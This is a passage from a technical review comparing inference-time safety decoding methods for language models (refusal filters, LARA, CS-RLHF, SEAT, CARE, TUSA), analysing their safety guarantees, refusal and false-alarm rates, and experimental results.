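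The designer has to check that the refusal passes. Safe RLHF's cost model scores a response together with its prompt, so the same refusal can get different scores after different prompts, and the model has scored at least one refusal as unsafe. If the program assigns costs by token, an empty response avoids the problem because it has no tokens.

Since such a simple filter achieves almost-sure safety, the guarantee alone is no reason to choose a more elaborate method. Keeping the responses useful is harder. In Ji and colleagues' test, a filter would have replaced 70.5% of Alpaca's single responses with the refusal, compared with 9% of the responses from InferenceGuard's much slower search. A refusal is often acceptable when a prompt asks for harmful help, but it leaves out useful information, such as the fact that selling counterfeit goods is illegal.

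False alarms add to the refusals. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports a test on 1,000 labelled responses from the Safe RLHF data. The Safe RLHF cost model flagged all 534 harmful responses, but it flagged 422 of the 466 harmless ones too. A filter with the same cut-off would therefore withhold 91% of the harmless ones. The paper's own classifier, trained on the same data for this test, flagged 22 harmless responses (5%) and missed 8 harmful ones (1.5%).

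The result for the Safe RLHF model is surprisingly bad. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 87% agreement on harmlessness between a cost model from the same family and people's judgements of 100 responses. Both results could be right if the model ranks responses well but its cut-off is too low. A designer could then raise the cut-off without retraining.

The filter also delays the text, because the program can't show a response until it has checked all of it. At Alpaca's measured speed, a 1,000-token answer would take almost nine seconds to appear. If costs are non-negative and the program can measure them token by token, it can show each token after checking that the running total is within budget. When the next token would exceed the budget, the program stops and prints a notice that has no safety cost. Every response stays within budget, but some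 will break off mid-sentence, after the user has read the start of a harmful answer.

### Fitting one multiplier for all prompts

A program can refuse less often by sampling several responses and ranking them by a weighted combination of reward and safety cost. Ji and colleagues set the weight by hand in their Lagrangian baselines. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* introduces LARA, a method that fits the weight to data.

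LARA starts from the policy with the highest average reward that keeps the average cost within $d$ and stays close to the base model. A parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is held to the base model. For a given multiplier $\lambda$, the best policy returns each response with probability

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

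where $r$ is the reward and $c$ the safety cost of the whole response. Raising $\lambda$ moves probability towards low-cost responses, so the average cost never rises. A program can therefore find the right $\lambda$ by binary search, moving up if the average cost is over the limit and down if it is under.

In the experiments, the calibration set had 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. The program scores these 40,000 responses once and reweights them for each trial value of $\lambda$ without generating new text. It then repeats the fit on 10,000 random resamples, which takes about two minutes, and uses the 97.5th percentile of the results in case real prompts differ from the calibration prompts. To answer a user, it samples 20 responses and returns the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$.

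The multiplier $\lambda$ controls the average safety cost, but it doesn't keep every response within the budget. Suppose the base model gives two responses to a prompt with equal probability. A has a reward of 2 and a safety cost of 4, and B has a reward of 1 and no safety cost. The budget is 1 and $\beta = 1$. With $\lambda = 0$, the policy returns A 73% of the time, for an average cost of 2.9. With $\lambda \approx 0.52$, it returns A 25% of the time, for an average cost of 1. This satisfies the constraint, even though the cost of A is four times the budget.

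The paper states that its constraint is on expected cost. A policy constrained on each response would give every over-budget response probability zero and weight the others by $\exp(r/\beta)$, with no multiplier to fit. LARA's ranking instead lets higher reward offset higher safety cost. With the multiplier of 0.6 that the paper uses for one model, a response with 5 more points of safety cost than another still ranks higher if its reward is more than 3 points higher.

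The ranking also differs from the policy the multiplier was fitted for, because it always takes the top response instead of sampling. In the example, ranking with $\lambda = 0.52$ picks B unless all 20 samples are A, which happens about once in a million attempts, so the average cost is close to 0, well below the budget of 1. The fitted multiplier is in general an approximation for best-of-N, although the paper treats it as the exact solution.

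In practice the approximation worked well. The next table gives the results for Llama-3.2-3B with 20 samples per prompt.

| Limit on average cost | Fitted multiplier | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none works | – |

The average cost met every achievable limit. Tightening the limit from −4.25 to −4.50 required a multiplier $\lambda$ ten times as large, and no multiplier could bring the average down to −5. As $\lambda$ grows, the policy comes closer to returning the lowest-cost sample for every prompt, and the average cost can't go below the average for those samples.

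According to the paper, its cost model was trained only on rankings, so only differences between scores are meaningful. These limits therefore don't measure how harmful the average response is. The main experiments used a limit of −4 for Llama and 0.8 for a second model, Qwen-2.5-3B, because Llama's average cost was already low before reranking and Qwen's was not.

The paper also proves that the fitted multiplier is probably close to the ideal one if the calibration set is large enough. But if all rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, $\beta$ is 1 and the search covers multipliers up to 1, the theorem applies only with more than 9 million responses per prompt, and the experiment used 20. The measured averages in the table are therefore better evidence that the calibration works.

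A separate pair of reward and cost models graded responses to 1,024 test prompts. LARA with best-of-20 had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the decoding methods tested on Llama. It was about as harmless as SafeDPO, a fine-tuning method, but more helpful. Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, did better than all of these methods.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, helpfulness and harmlessness scores stayed about the same whether the multiplier $\lambda$ was zero, at its fitted value or higher. The paper attributes this to GPT-4o-mini merging the two qualities, since its ratings for them had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the other graders. That is plausible, but the other graders came from the research group whose data trained LARA's cost model, so the multiplier may also have improved their scores in ways that don't carry over to other judges. Human ratings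 could settle the question.

### A fixed penalty for going over the limit

The method in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, called CS-RLHF, penalises only the part of the safety cost that exceeds the limit. During training, it applies a fixed penalty weight to the excess of the *average* cost. During decoding, it samples $N$ responses and returns the one with the highest score

$$u(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; c(x,y) - d\big)$$

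If $\lambda$ is large enough, LARA picks a response with a cost of 0.1 over a slightly more helpful one with a cost of 0.4. With a limit of 0.5, CS-RLHF treats both as safe and picks the more helpful one.

This rule guarantees that each selected response has a cost of at most $d + \epsilon$ if at least one of the $N$ candidates is within the limit and $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward.

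The proof assumes that the safe candidate has a reward of at least zero. Suppose rewards range from −10 to 10, $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 100. A safe refusal with a reward of −8 scores −8. A response with a reward of 9 and a cost 0.15 over the limit scores $9 - 15 = -6$, so it wins even though its excess is more than $\epsilon$. Doubling the weight to $2R_{\max}/\epsilon$ fixes the proof, because two rewards can't differ by more than $2R_{\max}$.

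The weight then has to be large. CS-RLHF's costs are probabilities between 0 and 1. With a limit of 0.5 and rewards from −10 to 10, a weight of 30 gives an $\epsilon$ of 0.67, which allows any cost. In the paper's training experiments, a weight of 30 kept all test responses within the limit but made many of them less helpful. In decoding, the budget version of best-of-N avoids the problem because its ranking needs no $\epsilon$ or $\lambda$.

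The paper also describes a softer rule that picks among the candidates at random, favouring high scores, so that errors in the scores do less damage. This rule loses the guarantee for individual responses, because it can pick any over-limit candidate among the samples.

"Certifiable" therefore covers the selected response as well as the average cost in training, but only if the decoder has sampled a safe candidate. If all $N$ candidates are over the limit, the decoder still returns one of them, so it doesn't guarantee safety with probability one.

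To test the decoder, the paper sampled 10 responses to each of 80 prompts, and a human expert judged the selected ones.

| Judged by the expert | CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 76 of 80 (95%) | 49 of 80 (61%) |
| Helpful | 73 of 80 (91%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Both | 73 of 80 (91%) | 44 of 80 (55%) |

The paper's summary of "over 90%" against 60% is accurate. With 80 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for CS-RLHF's safety rate is about 88% to 98%, so its lead over Safe RLHF is too large to be due to chance. But the two systems use different fine-tuned language models, and most of the gain seems to come from training, with very little from selection.

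A second experiment in the paper supports this. It used four models, one trained with each combination of the two cost models and two training objectives, and people judged a single response per prompt.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Lagrangian | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Lagrangian | 75.3% | 65.6% |
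| CS-RLHF | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The full CS-RLHF model was already safe 93.6% of the time with a single response, so choosing among ten added little or nothing. Safe RLHF didn't improve either. It was safe 64% of the time with one response and 61% with the best of ten. The two experiments drew prompts from the same collection, but not necessarily the same prompts, so small differences aren't meaningful. Changing both the cost model and the objective raised safety by almost 30 points, much more than the 6 and 11 points from changing only one of them.

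### Watching the text as it grows

LARA and CS-RLHF score complete responses. Two other systems check the text during generation, as InferenceGuard does, and both are designed to avoid spoiling good answers.

SEAT, by Tan and colleagues, is a defence against jailbreaks. It explores several branches of text, uses a reward to choose among them, and monitors a smoothed risk signal. They compared it with eight other methods on four sets of attacks and two sets of ordinary prompts, and report that it resisted attacks better and answered ordinary prompts better. They claim no formal guarantee in their abstract.

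Accumulated risk can resemble a remaining budget or differ from it completely, depending on how a system accumulates it. If it adds up non-negative risks and stops at a fixed limit, it has a safety budget that it counts upwards instead of downwards. Smoothing works differently. A common form is the moving average

$$m_t = 0.9\, m_{t-1} + 0.1\, l_t$$

where $l_t$ is the risk of the latest token. (This is a textbook formula, chosen for illustration, and SEAT's may differ.) The table applies it to the rude answer and the answer with the poison dose from the previous section, and to 120 tokens of computer advice in which the word "kill" sets off a false alarm of 1.

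| Answer | Total | Highest moving average | Average over the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude throughout | 12.8 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Poison dose at the end | 8 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| One false alarm | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

A moving average with a limit of 0.3 blocks the poison dose and allows the rude answer, while a budget of 10 does the opposite. The moving average also stays under its limit during the false alarm. An average over the whole answer fails in the same way as the budget.

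A moving average can't replace a budget, though, because the effect of earlier tokens fades. Ten harmless tokens after the poison dose bring the average down from 0.35 to 0.12, so a program has to check it at every token, not only at the end. A moving average also doesn't limit total harm. If every token in an answer has a risk of 0.25, the average never reaches the limit of 0.3, however long the answer gets, while a budget of 10 stops the answer after 40 tokens. A decoder could enforce both limits by keeping only one more number in the state.

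*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checks text with a *guard model*, a separate model that detects unsafe content. New tokens first go into a buffer. If the guard model finds a problem, *CARE* removes the unsafe tokens and has the language model critique them. The model then continues from the point before the removed tokens, with the critique in its context. Hu and colleagues report a low rate of harmful responses, high quality and little disruption for the user. Their abstract, too, claims no formal guarantee.

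The buffer is a compromise between showing text immediately and holding back the whole response. At Alpaca's speed, a 40-token buffer would delay the first word by about a third of a second, plus the guard model's running time. But if a passage becomes recognisably harmful only at its 60th token, the user has already seen the first 20, and the program can't take them back.

CARE's critique has an advantage over InferenceGuard's retry because it can identify what was wrong and leave the harmless wording alone. It also takes extra time only when the guard model flags the output, whereas InferenceGuard samples many continuations for every prompt. However, the critique depends on the language model's ability to recognise the problem, so it would probably help less with a model like Alpaca that has no safety training.

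CARE's rollback could be combined with a safety budget. The program would release text from the buffer only if its cost fits the remaining budget, and it would end the response with a zero-cost notice after a fixed number of failed attempts. If costs are never negative, every response would be within budget, and the user could start reading almost immediately.

### Checking only some of the tokens

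The existing system MARA uses a network of about 4 million parameters to accept or reject each token that a much larger model proposes. Zhu and colleagues found that this network is close to guessing on most tokens. Their method, TUSA, lets it intervene only when it is confident and the token matters.

The supervisor outputs a probability of accepting and of rejecting. TUSA measures its confidence as

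$$C_t = \ln 2 - H_t$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy of those two probabilities. At 50–50 the confidence is 0, and at 90–10 it is 0.37. TUSA multiplies it by $S_t$, a number from 0 to 1 that is higher for words that appear in fewer documents. "The" is near 0, while "trafficking" is high. The program consults the supervisor's verdict if

$$C_t\, S_t \;\ge\; \alpha \times \text{(average of this product over the last 10 tokens)}$$

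If the verdict is to reject, the program tries the next most likely token. Otherwise it keeps the large model's choice.

Zhu and colleagues report that TUSA improved "safety preference" over MARA by up to 15.6%. This figure is the share of prompts on which TUSA's answer was both more helpful and more harmless, minus the share on which it was worse in both respects. In the test that produced this figure, TUSA had 61 wins, 30 losses and 108 ties. Most of the advantage came from helpfulness, where TUSA won 135 comparisons and lost 63. On harmlessness alone, it won 94 and lost 105.

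The pattern extends to other tests. Zhu and colleagues compared TUSA with MARA on three safety benchmarks with five language models. TUSA's answers were less harmless in nine of the 15 comparisons, eight of them with the three Mistral models. With the two Llama models, its answers were usually at least slightly more harmless. So checking fewer tokens improved the balance between the two qualities but generally made the Mistral models' answers less safe.

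It mattered which tokens the program checked. Zhu and colleagues tested a version in which the supervisor intervened just as often but at random tokens, and TUSA beat it by 6 to 12 points on average, depending on the benchmark.

TUSA saves almost no time. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the supervisor's evaluations from 5.4 to 1.6 per token, but the total running time was about the same as MARA's because the large model accounted for 94% of it.

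The rule for choosing tokens also has gaps. Common words such as "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Zhu and colleagues argue that high confidence can make up for such a word's low $S_t$, but confidence can't exceed $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. For a word with an $S_t$ of 0.05, the product is therefore at most about 0.035. The threshold is also a problem because it is $\alpha$ times the recent average, so it rises when the average does. Zhu and colleagues set $\alpha$ separately for each model and benchmark, and used 1.2 for Llama-3.1-8B on two of the three safety benchmarks. At that setting, a passage in which every token has the same high product never triggers a check, because no token reaches 1.2 times the average.

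TUSA has no safety guarantee. A method that skips tokens can't keep a response within a safety budget by itself, because it doesn't measure the cost of the skipped tokens. It would have to check the complete response at the end, which means using the refusal filter again.

### The methods side by side

The refusal filter can follow any of the other methods, and its refusal would then replace whatever the last column gives.

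| Method | What it tracks | When it checks | What it constrains | If it finds no safe candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal filter | Total safety cost | After one full response | The cost of every response, with probability one | Returns the refusal |
| InferenceGuard | Remaining budget, a critic's prediction, or both | After each block of tokens | Aims to limit the cost of every response | Retries once, then continues with the best failed text |
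| LARA | Reward minus weighted safety cost | After 20 full responses | Average cost | Returns the top-ranked response |
| CS-RLHF | Reward minus a penalty for the excess cost | After 10 full responses | The cost of each response, within $\epsilon$, if a safe candidate exists | Returns the top-ranked response |
| SEAT | Risk smoothed over the sequence | During generation | No formal limit claimed | Apparently refuses |
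| CARE | The guard model's verdict | During generation, using a buffer | No formal limit claimed | Rolls back and tries again after a critique |
| TUSA | The supervisor's confidence times the word's rarity | At selected tokens | No formal limit | Tries the next most likely token |
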